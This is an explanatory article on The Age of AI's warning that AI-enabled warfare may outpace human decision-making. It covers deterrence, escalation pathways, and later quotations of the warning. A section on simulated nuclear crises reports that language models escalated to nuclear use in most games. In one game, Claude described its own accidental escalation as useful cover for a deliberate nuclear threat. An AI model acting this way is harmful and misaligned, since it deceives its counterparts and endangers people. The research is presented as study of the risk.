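# The Age of AI's warning that AI warfare may outpace human deliberation

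## What the book says about the speed of AI warfare

*The Age of AI* is a book on artificial intelligence (AI) by the American diplomat Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 2 November 2021. Most of the book concerns how AI affects knowledge, life online and how people see themselves, but Chapter 5, "Security and World Order", deals with war. The chapter warns that AI could make military action move faster than leaders think and negotiate, and that rivals could then slide into a war neither chose.

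Kissinger (1923–2023) taught history and government at Harvard for two decades before he became National Security Advisor and Secretary of State under Presidents Nixon and Ford, according to Hachette Book Group's biography *Henry A Kissinger*. He received the Nobel Peace Prize. He was ninety-eight when the book came out. Schmidt led Google's growth for more than a decade, according to the British publisher John Murray Press, and later led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress. Huttenlocher is dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

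At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger recalled that the partnership began when he tried to skip a lecture on AI, a subject he knew nothing about, and Schmidt stopped him at the door and talked him into going back in. Informal discussion groups followed, and then the three began to meet regularly. Robert Work and Yll Bajraktari of Schmidt's commission commented on drafts of the security chapter, so people close to American defence policy read it before publication. Newsweek carried an excerpt, *Machines Don't Blink* (2021), in its issue of 12 November. In the introduction, the magazine's editor wrote that the authors "conclude that humans remain essential to the equation", a line that does not appear in the book.

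### The strategic terms

Much of the chapter's vocabulary comes from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The authors call it "a psychological strategy of negative objectives" because it succeeds only when an opponent decides not to act, and nobody can prove afterwards what the threat prevented. The threat deters little if a surprise attack can destroy the weapons behind it, so the United States spread its nuclear forces across land, sea and air to keep a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

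Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Second-strike forces support it because a first strike gains very little if the victim can still retaliate. The 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare, machine miscalculation and accidents among several possible threats to stability, but says the outcome fundamentally depends on second-strike capabilities.

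A conflict escalates when it grows in violence or scope, and the escalation is inadvertent when no side intended it. *The Age of AI* uses 1914 as its model of inadvertent escalation. Europe's great powers had mass armies, railways to move them, and alliance pledges to mobilise fast and together. When an assassin killed the heir to the Habsburg throne, governments followed their plans into a general war whose results "bore no relation to any of the parties' original war aims". Schedules and pledges outpaced diplomacy even without computers, and *The Age of AI* warns that this could happen again on much shorter schedules.

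Decision time is the time leaders have between a warning and the moment they must act. In the nuclear case, the warning comes from early warning systems, the sensors and analysts that detect and assess an incoming attack. Cold War strategists already wanted more decision time. They explored missile defences partly to widen what The Age of AI calls the "decisional window", so that leaders could gather information, correct a misreading or try diplomacy. Perversely, the prospect of defences increased the demand for offensive weapons that could get through them.

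*The Age of AI* also distinguishes between systems with a human *in the loop*, who must authorise an action before the machine takes it, and systems with a human *on the loop*, who only monitors and may intervene. The book's next sentence seems to swap the two. It warns that "the latter form" of weapon, which grammatically is the one that needs authorisation, could come to defend a border or pursue a whole objective "without substantial human involvement", but that description fits a system with a human on the loop. A person on the loop can stop the machine only if there is time to notice that something has gone wrong, so machine speed weakens this kind of control first.

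### The wording of the warning

*The Age of AI* makes its plainest statement about speed at the end of chapter 5. With little hedging, it forecasts that once armed forces use AI in a conflict, the technology's speed "all but ensures" that AI will "impose results at a pace faster than diplomacy can unfold". The sentence compares AI's speed with that of diplomacy, which relies on slow exchanges of messages and meetings between governments.

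*The Age of AI* argues that states must keep "AIs operating faster than human decision makers" from taking "irretrievable actions with strategic consequences". This rule covers actions that are fast, cannot be undone and matter to the conflict as a whole. A program that blocks an intrusion into a computer network within milliseconds would not break it if a person could later undo what the program did. The book does not say when an action becomes strategic, and even a small strike could have strategic consequences when tensions are high.

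*The Age of AI* advises leaders that adversaries should try to agree on a mechanism for making irrevocable decisions "at a pace conducive to human thought and deliberation" and "survival".

"AI warfare may outpace human deliberation" summarizes these passages, but the sentence does not appear in the chapter. The summary is fair, though it merges a forecast about diplomacy, a prohibition on certain machine actions and a proposal for talks between enemies. Quotations are best taken directly from the book, since even a close and friendly review, Gardels's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, changes a few of the book's words.

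Elsewhere in the chapter, *The Age of AI* gives the example of μZero, an AI that has flown US Air Force aircraft and operated their radar in tests. Its developers let it make "final calls" that no human could override, but limited it to those two jobs. The book adds that other countries may show less restraint. It says an AI that flies an aircraft or scans for targets will in most cases work "faster than the speed of human thought". A state under AI-enabled digital attack might have no time to evaluate the signs and might have to respond at once or lose the ability to respond. The book describes several ways such conflicts could escalate, including pre-emption (striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent) and a military version of a stock-market "flash crash".

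Leaders would also know less about what they faced, which would make their time to decide less useful. Cold War governments could count warheads and knew their yields. A trained AI is easy to copy, runs on fairly small machines and may change as it learns, so a government may be unsure what its rival's system, or even its own, can do. Huttenlocher and colleagues expect that when two such systems meet, neither side will know precisely what will happen.

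*The Age of AI* argues that the longer the United States and China go without a serious dialogue, the greater the chance of an accident in which technology and deployment schedules push both countries "into a crisis that neither seeks and both come to regret". The authors think such a crisis could include a global military conflict.

### What the warning covers

The Age of AI applies its warning to conventional, nuclear and cyber forces. It predicts that AI will make rivals harder to anticipate and conflicts harder to limit, even if states refrain from widely deploying lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human authorisation. Its most concrete passages about shrinking decision time concern digital attacks. It gives no comparable account of how AI would shorten the minutes a president has to respond to a report of incoming missiles.

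The Age of AI does not predict that any state will hand an AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It does mention that the Soviet Union reportedly explored a system that, once people had switched it on, could detect a nuclear strike and send out launch orders with no further human action. The book also says, about critical decisions in general, that "delegation of critical decisions to machines may grow inevitable" if policy makers come to think they cannot understand and answer an adversary in time without AI. It argues that human operators must monitor and control any AI action with potentially lethal effects. The book concedes that this will not prevent every error, but argues that it also keeps a person morally accountable.

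Seven weeks after publication, Schmidt told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the book's most important worry was "launch on warning systems", though chapter 5 covers a wider range of dangers. He added that nobody should want a computer to start a war by mistake. He said the core problem was "the compression of time", meaning that people may not have time to decide in an active cyberwar. Strategists normally use "launch on warning" for a policy of firing nuclear missiles on a report of attack, before the enemy's warheads land, and a human may still give the order. Schmidt was using the term for automatic weapons generally.

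The Age of AI says the answer to these dangers is "neither to despair nor disarm". The authors believe that nobody will uninvent nuclear, cyber or AI weapons, and that if the United States and its allies stopped work on them, the world would be less balanced and no more peaceful. They regard some automation as unavoidable because a highly networked society offers attackers too many points of entry for human operators to guard by hand. Defences will therefore have to run automatically "without ceding the essential elements of human control". The authors also praise an American distinction between AI-enabled weapons, which make human-conducted war more precise and more lethal, and AI weapons, which make lethal decisions on their own. The United States aims to confine itself to AI-enabled weapons. The authors call this wise but doubt that it is enough, because a system that learns may drift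 away from the limits its makers set. Critics later questioned how far arming and restraint can go together.

### Six tasks for leaders

The chapter closes with six tasks for leaders in the control of their arsenals:

1. Leaders of rival nations should talk to one another regularly, as their Cold War predecessors did, about the forms of war they do not wish to fight.
2. Leaders should give new attention to the unsolved problems of nuclear strategy, now that memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have faded.
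3. The leading cyber and AI powers should define their doctrines and limits, even if they keep parts of them secret, and look for points where these match their rivals'.
4. Each nuclear-armed state should carry out a fail-safe review of its command-and-control and early warning systems, to protect them against cyber threats and against unauthorised, inadvertent or accidental use of weapons.
5. Countries, above all the technologically advanced ones, should create accepted ways to maximise decision time in periods of tension and in extreme situations.
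6. The major AI powers should consider how to limit the further spread of military AI, and whether to back a wider non-proliferation effort with diplomacy and the threat of force.

Only the call for more decision time addresses speed directly, and it is among the harder tasks to carry out because states that fear one another must cooperate. A fail-safe review is easier to start. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes such reviews as periodic, comprehensive checks for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, and points out that a state can conduct one without negotiating with anybody. Talks between rivals are also difficult because, as Kissinger said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a government that warns an adversary about a dangerous technique may teach it something it had not yet developed.

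These two proposals have a history in nuclear policy. In December 2020, EFI Foundation (2020) published a proposal by the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and the former senator Sam Nunn for an American fail-safe review against cyber threats and "the unauthorized, inadvertent, or accidental use of a nuclear weapon". The book's fourth task uses the same three adjectives in the same order. Moniz and Nunn also wanted the review to look for ways to give US officials more warning and decision time.

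The wording of the decision-time task is even closer to that of the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), a group of current and former officials and experts that Moniz and Nunn convene with British, German and Russian colleagues. EASLG (2022) calls for "robust and accepted methods to increase decision time for leaders" and describes this as a "common conceptual goal" that links near-term and long-term steps for "managing instability and building mutual security". The book uses all three phrases almost unchanged. The group's wording is probably older. The Nuclear Threat Initiative used the last of these phrases when it announced a statement that the group had sent to more than thirty leaders and senior officials. That announcement welcomed the extension of the New START arms treaty, which the United States and Russia agreed to in early 2021.

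The book's remedy resembles a goal that the EASLG set for nuclear crises, which was to give leaders more time to decide when they fear that their country is under attack. The EASLG listed emerging technologies as a separate item, but in another statement, on the site of the Russian International Affairs Council, it warned that machine learning may remove humans from being "in" or "on" the loop during a response to an attack. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher joined the two concerns. They extended the goal to arsenals that mix nuclear, conventional, cyber and AI capabilities, and added that human beings must bear final responsibility for the use of advanced weapons. They did not say what the "accepted methods" for gaining time would be. EASLG (2024) repeated the call for more decision time, but still said only that creating such methods "could be" a common goal.

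## How speed could lead to escalation, and what the evidence shows

*The Age of AI* describes four ways in which speed and automation could lead rivals into a war that neither wants. Governments may build automatic counterattacks, strike first out of fear, rely on a faulty algorithm, or misread machines that do not signal the way people do. Scholars of nuclear strategy had studied most of these dangers before the book, and some of them argue that automation can also give leaders more time.

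### Automatic counterattack

The Age of AI describes a digital attack that leaves the victim no time to evaluate the signs. A government that expects such an attack builds a system that strikes back automatically, and its rival learns of the system and builds one too. Each government has acted defensively, but together they have removed the time a person would need to check whether an attack was real. At that point, the book warns, "the compulsion to act first may overwhelm the need to act wisely".

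*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) had already made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. It starts from a prediction by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, that algorithms would push fighting to "machine speed". A nuclear-armed state may then fear that an enemy could destroy its arsenal before it can respond. The state could protect itself by automating more of the launch process, keeping its weapons on higher alert, authorising field commanders in advance to fire, or adopting a doctrine of pre-emption. These measures make retaliation more certain, but they also leave fewer steps between a false alarm and a nuclear strike.

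According to the same paper, automation could have the opposite effect. Faster processing of sensor data could warn leaders sooner. Faster launch procedures could let them wait longer before deciding, because carrying out the decision would take less time.

The Soviet Perimeter system shows how this could work. Accounts of it differ, and some former officials said the Soviet Union never deployed it. In the version Horowitz and colleagues describe, leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and its sensors would watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period of between fifteen minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officers said the purpose was to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to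 "use or lose" their missiles on an ambiguous warning if they knew retaliation was certain.

Perimeter let leaders wait because it responded only after nuclear explosions, whereas the book's automatic counterattack would commit them at the first signs of an attack. Perimeter was still dangerous because the Soviet Union kept it secret, so American leaders could have misjudged the risks that Moscow was willing to run.

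### Pre-emption

A state that fears its rival's automatic systems has a reason to disable them before they can act. If its strike succeeds, nobody can find out whether the rival would have attacked, so needless strikes are hard for governments to recognize and learn from.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why decision time matters. Suppose a state loses 60 if it strikes first, whether or not the enemy was about to attack. It loses 100 if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. If the state waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability of an attack, so it does better to strike whenever it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If an ambiguous warning leads it to put the chance at 65%, it strikes, with a 35% risk that no attack was coming.

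Now suppose the state has time to consult a second, independent sensor that is right 95% of the time. If this sensor also reports an attack, the probability becomes

(0.65 × 0.95) ÷ (0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05) ≈ 97%.

If the sensor reports no attack, the probability becomes

(0.65 × 0.05) ÷ (0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.95) ≈ 9%.

The state strikes if the sensor reports an attack and holds back if it doesn't. It now attacks needlessly only if no attack was coming and the sensor wrongly reports one, which has a probability of 0.35 × 0.05, or about 2%. Checking also introduces a chance of about 3% that an attack is coming and the sensor misses it. Even so, the state's expected cost falls from 60 to about 41.

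The leaders in this example launch more needless attacks with one sensor than with two because they have no time to check, not because they are more aggressive. With these numbers, they should wait for the second reading unless a real attack has more than about a three-in-four chance of landing before the reading arrives.

The example assumes that the second sensor is known to be right 95% of the time, but nobody could know that about a real one. Extra minutes help only if leaders can use them to learn something reliable, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no data on what reliably precedes a pre-emptive nuclear attack. A warning system may perform well for years in peacetime and so gain trust that this record does not justify in a crisis.

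The example also depends on how much a state would lose by striking first, which is more when its rival has a second-strike capability. If that loss rises from 60 to 80, a 65% warning no longer justifies an attack. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, bases his later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, on this kind of reasoning. He argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI, while states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting.

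AI could weaken that confidence by helping a state find its rival's missiles and submarines. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country and hit them all before they moved. Horowitz and colleagues explain that small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited power and poor communications. But they add that a government may act on a mistaken belief that its forces are vulnerable. It could raise alert levels or delegate launch authority in response to a capability its rival does not have.

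History gives some reason to doubt that fear alone often leads to pre-emption. The 2019 paper finds no known case of an accidental war. It also cites an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". That record comes from crises in which people usually had hours or days to think, so it is weaker evidence about crises that unfold in minutes.

### Errors that spread

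An algorithm may also make a mistake. The Age of AI compares this risk to a stock-market flash crash, in which automated trading programs react to one another and drive prices down before anyone understands why. In war, one side's system could misread an event and act on it. The other side's system would respond, and the first would treat that response as proof of hostility. No outside authority can halt the weapons of two hostile states the way an exchange can halt trading.

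Engineers call a system "tightly coupled" when one event leads directly to the next with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in. Automation tends to tighten the coupling and speed up the events, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Their best-known example of a near miss is from 1983, when a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The system gave the report its highest level of confidence, and a screen flashed the word "launch". The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had what he called "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the chance of a real attack at about 50%. He correctly reported the alert as a malfunction.

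Petrov used his authority to doubt the machine, but other operators with the same authority have deferred to it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision to fire in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army researchers blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Psychologists call this automation bias, and it means that giving people more time to decide doesn't prevent errors if they still defer to the computer.

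Horowitz offers a more hopeful view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, so a known risk of error may make both cautious. He expects that as a technology matures, users will first trust it too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz says the evidence to decide between the optimistic and pessimistic accounts does not yet exist, because AI's use in nuclear systems is too recent.

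### Machines as opponents

Leaders in a crisis look for signs of what their opponents intend. They may read a pause as an offer to talk, or a limited strike as a warning. *The Age of AI* argues that leaders cannot read machines or signal to them as they would with human opponents. A pause in an automated attack might be a deliberate concession, a software fault or preparation for the next wave.

Software also makes threats harder to communicate. A government might want to deter an attack by announcing that its response will be automatic, but it cannot easily prove that the program exists or works as announced. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver does not know that the first can no longer turn.

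Human opponents can also misread each other slowly, without autonomous weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American power and warn when a pre-emptive strike might be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched their leaders' suspicions of the United States. The program's results then strengthened those suspicions, which contributed to a war scare in 1983. Because the problem built up over years, more time to decide in the final minutes would not have corrected the data.

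### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI models make decisions in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously, and their options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

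At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited battlefield use, in 95% of the games. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Full nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, but a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more violent one turned it into full nuclear war. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited". No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

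The simulated accidents resemble situations that The Age of AI warns about, in which errors occur and opponents' intentions are hard to read. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. In one game, Claude described its own accident in its written reasoning as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

The results also changed under time pressure. Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not. Payne scored actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and full nuclear war was 1,000. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 in the open-ended games to 900 in the games with deadlines. Against the other models, it won none of its open-ended games but six of its eight games with deadlines. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

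These experiments test what models choose, not how having less time affects human leaders. The deadlines limited how many turns were left in the game, but the models still went through every stage of reasoning on each turn. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

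*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in between 8% and 22%. The answers were also unstable. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

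Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, which averaged about thirty separate choices each, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no opponent responding. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games that long would still include it. The remaining difference between the results may come from the way Payne's games build up over many turns, or from their rules. Neither study had human players for comparison, so neither shows whether people would have been more restrained.

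### Nuclear decisions and fast targeting

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that studies like Payne's draw attention to the wrong danger. The essay says that the models reached for nuclear weapons "95% of the time", which confuses the share of games with the share of decisions, but its main argument does not depend on that figure. It holds that political leaders will not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. There are no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy could try to deceive it. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control.

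The essay rejects the fear of a machine launch and considers three other dangers more likely. An AI arms race could make states feel less secure, deception and overconfidence could lead to miscalculation, and new weapons could shorten the time people have to decide. The last point supports the concern about decision time in *The Age of AI*, and the essay adds the account of missile warning times that the book lacks. Hypersonic glide weapons are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them, an ability the essay attributes partly to AI-enabled guidance. It estimates that these weapons could cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. People under that much pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis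 came in its first days.

The 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran shows how far AI has already sped up conventional targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) divides the day by the opening weeks' average of about 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each decision, though teams working in parallel may have had longer. On the first day, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Arquilla blames old data and people who did not check it against recent satellite images. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released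 its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The case is serious evidence that fast targeting can leave too little room for human checks, but much weaker evidence about escalation between nuclear powers, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. The comparison is also limited because, as AI Frontiers points out, Maven's users were searching for thousands of targets, many of them moving, while nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen long in advance.

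## How the warning has been quoted

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher spread their warning about speed across several passages of chapter 5, and later writers have picked out different ones. Early readers quoted the book itself. From 2023, journalists could also quote shorter remarks by Kissinger and Schmidt, and in some of these "speed" means something else.

### Gardels and the case for talks

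When the book was new, Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema magazine, quoted its passages on speed at length to argue that the United States and China urgently needed to talk. In his account, the Cold War rivals avoided a nuclear exchange because their leaders stayed in constant contact and could count each other's warheads. American and Chinese leaders were "barely on speaking terms" and could only guess at each other's AI and cyber weapons, so each side had reason to arm for the worst case.

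Chapter 5 supports this argument. Huttenlocher and colleagues call the United States and China the world's primary AI powers and suggest that the two countries agree not to fight a technologically advanced war with each other. They also suggest that a group of senior officials in each government warn its president about emerging dangers. But Gardels gives speed more weight than the book does. He introduces the passages on human control and decision time with the words "Above all", while the book lists decision time fifth among six unranked tasks. He also leaves out the book's plainest forecast, that AI would outpace diplomacy, although he quotes the sentence just before it.

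Some of his quotations differ from the British edition of the book:

| Subject | Gardels | British edition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated defences | "the essential element of human control" | "the essential elements of human control" |
| Decision time | "the common conceptual goal" | "a common conceptual goal" |
| Pace of decisions | "decisions that may be irrevocable" | "decisions that may prove irrevocable" |
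| Spread of military AI | powers should "undertake a systematic nonproliferation effort" | powers should consider "whether to undertake a systemic nonproliferation effort" |

The first and third changes are harmless. Writing "the" instead of "a" slightly strengthens the claim by making decision time sound like the only goal rivals should share. The last change alters the meaning. After raising the idea, the book asks who the "aspiring acquirers" of dangerous AI are and who would enforce the limits, and it concedes that the nuclear powers had "mixed success" with the same idea. Gardels turns these open questions into advice to block the acquirers, so someone who read only his article would think the book had answered them.

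Gardels may have worked from an advance copy, which publishers often revise before publication. "May be" for "may prove" looks more like an editor's revision than a copying mistake. An earlier draft might even have recommended the non-proliferation effort outright, in which case the error would not be his.

### Johnson's account of a flash war

*Nuclear Deterrence* (*Arms Control Today*, December 2023) reviews *AI and the Bomb*, James Johnson's study of nuclear strategy. It accurately quotes two lines from *The Age of AI*, but neither concerns speed. Kissinger and his co-authors write that the management of nuclear weapons "remains incomplete and fragmentary", and that the "unsolved riddles of nuclear strategy" need new attention. In *The Age of AI*, the first line leads into a contrast between countable warheads and AI.

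The reviewer also says that Johnson follows *The Age of AI* in using "AI" as shorthand for technologies including cyberspace, space systems, GPS and 3D printing. That description fits chapter 5 of *The Age of AI* poorly, because Huttenlocher and colleagues discuss cyber weapons and AI under separate headings and list them separately when describing modern arsenals.

The reviewer draws on Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* for an account of speed. The book opens with an imagined "flash war" between China and the United States in June 2025. The war involves both nuclear weapons and AI, lasts less than two hours and kills millions of people. Afterwards, nobody on either side can explain exactly what happened. According to Arms Control Today, the story shows that AI could cause a nuclear war without controlling nuclear weapons, because AI in neighbouring or seemingly unrelated systems could combine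 in ways that the people in charge cannot follow.

Johnson builds his argument on inadvertent escalation, a concept he takes from the political scientist Barry Posen. He expects faster systems and "compressed decision-making timeframes" to make crises harder to calm. He also draws on the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", which represents conflict as a series of steps from minor hostility to all-out war. Johnson thinks AI will add new rungs and shortcuts between them, so one government may believe its rival has climbed higher than it has, and have less time to discover the mistake.

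Other parts of his argument depend less on speed in battle. Johnson describes an "AI-security dilemma", a version of the old problem that one state's defences can look threatening to another. He gives three reasons why AI makes it worse:

- Breakthroughs may come so quickly that states feel they must move first.
- Governments may mistake civilian technology, such as communication satellites, for preparation to attack.
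- Private firms develop much of the technology outside any government's control.

He also warns of "catalytic" war, in which a terrorist group or a state without nuclear weapons uses AI to provoke nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. A forged video could do this over several days.

Johnson's flash war is a fictional scenario set in June 2025, and it did not happen. The scenario shows how a chain of events could unfold, but not how likely it is. His theory is still more detailed than the few paragraphs on escalation in *The Age of AI*, which may be why a reviewer interested in machine speed quoted Johnson on it.

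One of the review's lines on speed does come from a body that Schmidt chaired, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The reviewer quotes it to illustrate the pressure to move first. The commission said that not using AI against adversaries who operate at machine speed "is an invitation to disaster", which makes speed a reason to automate. *The Age of AI* accepts that reasoning for defence, but also treats the drive to automate as a danger that governments must moderate.

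The reviewer also suggests that other countries copy the American fail-safe review, which Congress ordered through the 2022 defence authorisation act. This is close to the book's fourth task, but the reviewer credits Sam Nunn and Ernest Moniz with campaigning for it.

### An edited television remark

Kissinger returned to the subject of speed in May 2023, in an interview with Ted Koppel for CBS News' *Henry Kissinger at 100*. *Henry Kissinger On A Potential Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (WNU Editor, 2023) reproduced the exchange. Koppel said that the United States had promised always to keep AI under human control, but that this was impossible in practice. Kissinger called human control "a highly desirable objective" and said that the speed of AI "will make it [human control] problematical in crisis situations".

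Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, a report for Fortune, quoted the words accurately but left out Koppel's question and the first half of the answer. Without them, "it" seems to mean AI itself, and the specific claim that people will struggle to control AI in a crisis becomes a general claim that fast AI is a problem. Asia Business Daily's *Kissinger*, the English version of a Korean report, omits the pronoun and states only that the speed of AI "will cause problems in crisis situations".

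OECD's *Henry Kissinger Warns of AI Arms Race and Loss of Human Control* (2023), an AI-generated summary on a site that tracks AI incidents, restores the connection with human oversight. It adds that speed and autonomy may "escalate conflicts", a claim that appears in the book but not in the exchange as WNU Editor reproduced it.

Kissinger was gloomier about control when he spoke to Koppel on television than he and his co-authors had been in 2021. *The Age of AI* insists that human beings must bear final responsibility in a crisis. Kissinger conceded to Koppel that this will be hardest in a crisis. He also described a second obstacle, which more time might not remove. If an AI recommends something that a president and his advisers find horrifyingly unwise, he said, "we cannot double-check it", because nobody can review everything the machine has learned.

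Ten days after the first Fortune report, Bove (2023) covered Kissinger's views on relations between the United States and China and compared those relations to the years before the First World War. In the book, 1914 is a lesson about mobilisation schedules that moved faster than diplomats. Bove uses it to make a point about destructive power, saying that the rivals now have nuclear weapons and may be creating "another tool that could wipe out mankind".

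### Two meanings of speed

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison write that AI "is advancing and spreading at a speed that makes lengthy negotiations impossible". They mean the years in which companies develop the technology and armed forces adopt it, whereas the book's similar forecast about diplomacy concerns a war that has already begun, in which events might take minutes or hours. They point out that nuclear arms control took decades, and want limits on AI in place before states build it into their security systems and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which they say some experts thought could happen within five years.

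The short time leaders have to decide in a crisis and the pace of AI research need different remedies. A hotline or an agreed pause could help leaders in a crisis but would do nothing about the pace of research. An early treaty on AI could still leave leaders with only minutes to judge a warning. Kissinger and Allison therefore concentrated on getting negotiations started, and proposed that Presidents Biden and Xi discuss AI privately when they met in San Francisco that November.

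Schmidt stayed closer to the original meaning. At a forum of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he told Moniz that "Compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk", according to Jaworek, who directs the organisation's nuclear policy programme. He had spoken of "the compression of time" soon after the book came out. His remark to Moniz is probably the best one-sentence summary of the warning by any of its authors, because it includes both the cause and what people stand to lose.

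Schmidt was less worried about the nuclear systems then in service, which he said relied on hard-to-hack floppy disks, but he expected modernisation to change that. He also proposed a "no-surprise" treaty barring states from testing new systems in secret, because a rival that detected a secret test might react to it. The Age of AI similarly calls for each rival to know "in general terms" what the other is doing.

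In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, an essay for Time in November 2025 on the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, Schmidt worries that AI systems may "outpace and outsmart" the people trying to control them. His main concern is that AI can now reason, act as an agent and circulate in versions that anyone can modify. He does not discuss the speed of war. The book he discusses is *Genesis*, which he wrote with Kissinger and Craig Mundie. He also reports that Kissinger said in his final years that AI could be "as consequential as the advent of nuclear weapons", but less predictable. Chapter 5 of *The Age of AI* contains the same phrase and calls the effects of AI "more diverse, diffuse, and unpredictable". Kissinger may well have repeated the thought in conversation, but he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had already published it in 2021.

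The historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, quotes *The Age of AI* once in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution. The passage is about whether people gain or lose knowledge when software learns a model that no human can understand. For Kissinger's views on arms control, Ferguson links to the article Kissinger wrote with Allison.

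Ferguson also fears pre-emption, but over a longer period than the book describes. He argues that American companies were at least six months ahead of China in AI models that can find and exploit software weaknesses, and that China might therefore try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before the United States could use that advantage. A government in that position would have weeks or months to deliberate. The danger would come from its fear of falling behind, which extra time to decide in a crisis would not remove.

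Only a systematic count could show whether people now quote the later remarks more often than the book, though the examples about speed lean that way. Gardels quoted the book on speed, but Bove quoted the CBS interview. Ferguson and the Arms Control Today reviewer quoted the book on other subjects. Gizmodo used chapter 5 to explain why AI is hard to predict, and so why deterrence and disarmament may work less well against it.

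### Who gets the credit

Specialists often credit the idea to other people. Payne introduces his simulated nuclear crises with a survey of earlier research, where he says that Paul Scharre, in works from 2018 and 2023, warned of the risks "when algorithmic speed outpaces human deliberation". He credits Johnson with arguing that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the signals that rivals rely on. The survey does not mention *The Age of AI*.

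Payne's description of Scharre's warning is closer to the familiar phrase "AI warfare may outpace human deliberation" than any sentence in chapter 5 is. That does not prove where the phrase came from, since two writers could easily arrive at similar words. But Scharre's first work on the list appeared three years before *The Age of AI*, and he also co-wrote the 2019 paper on automation and nuclear stability.

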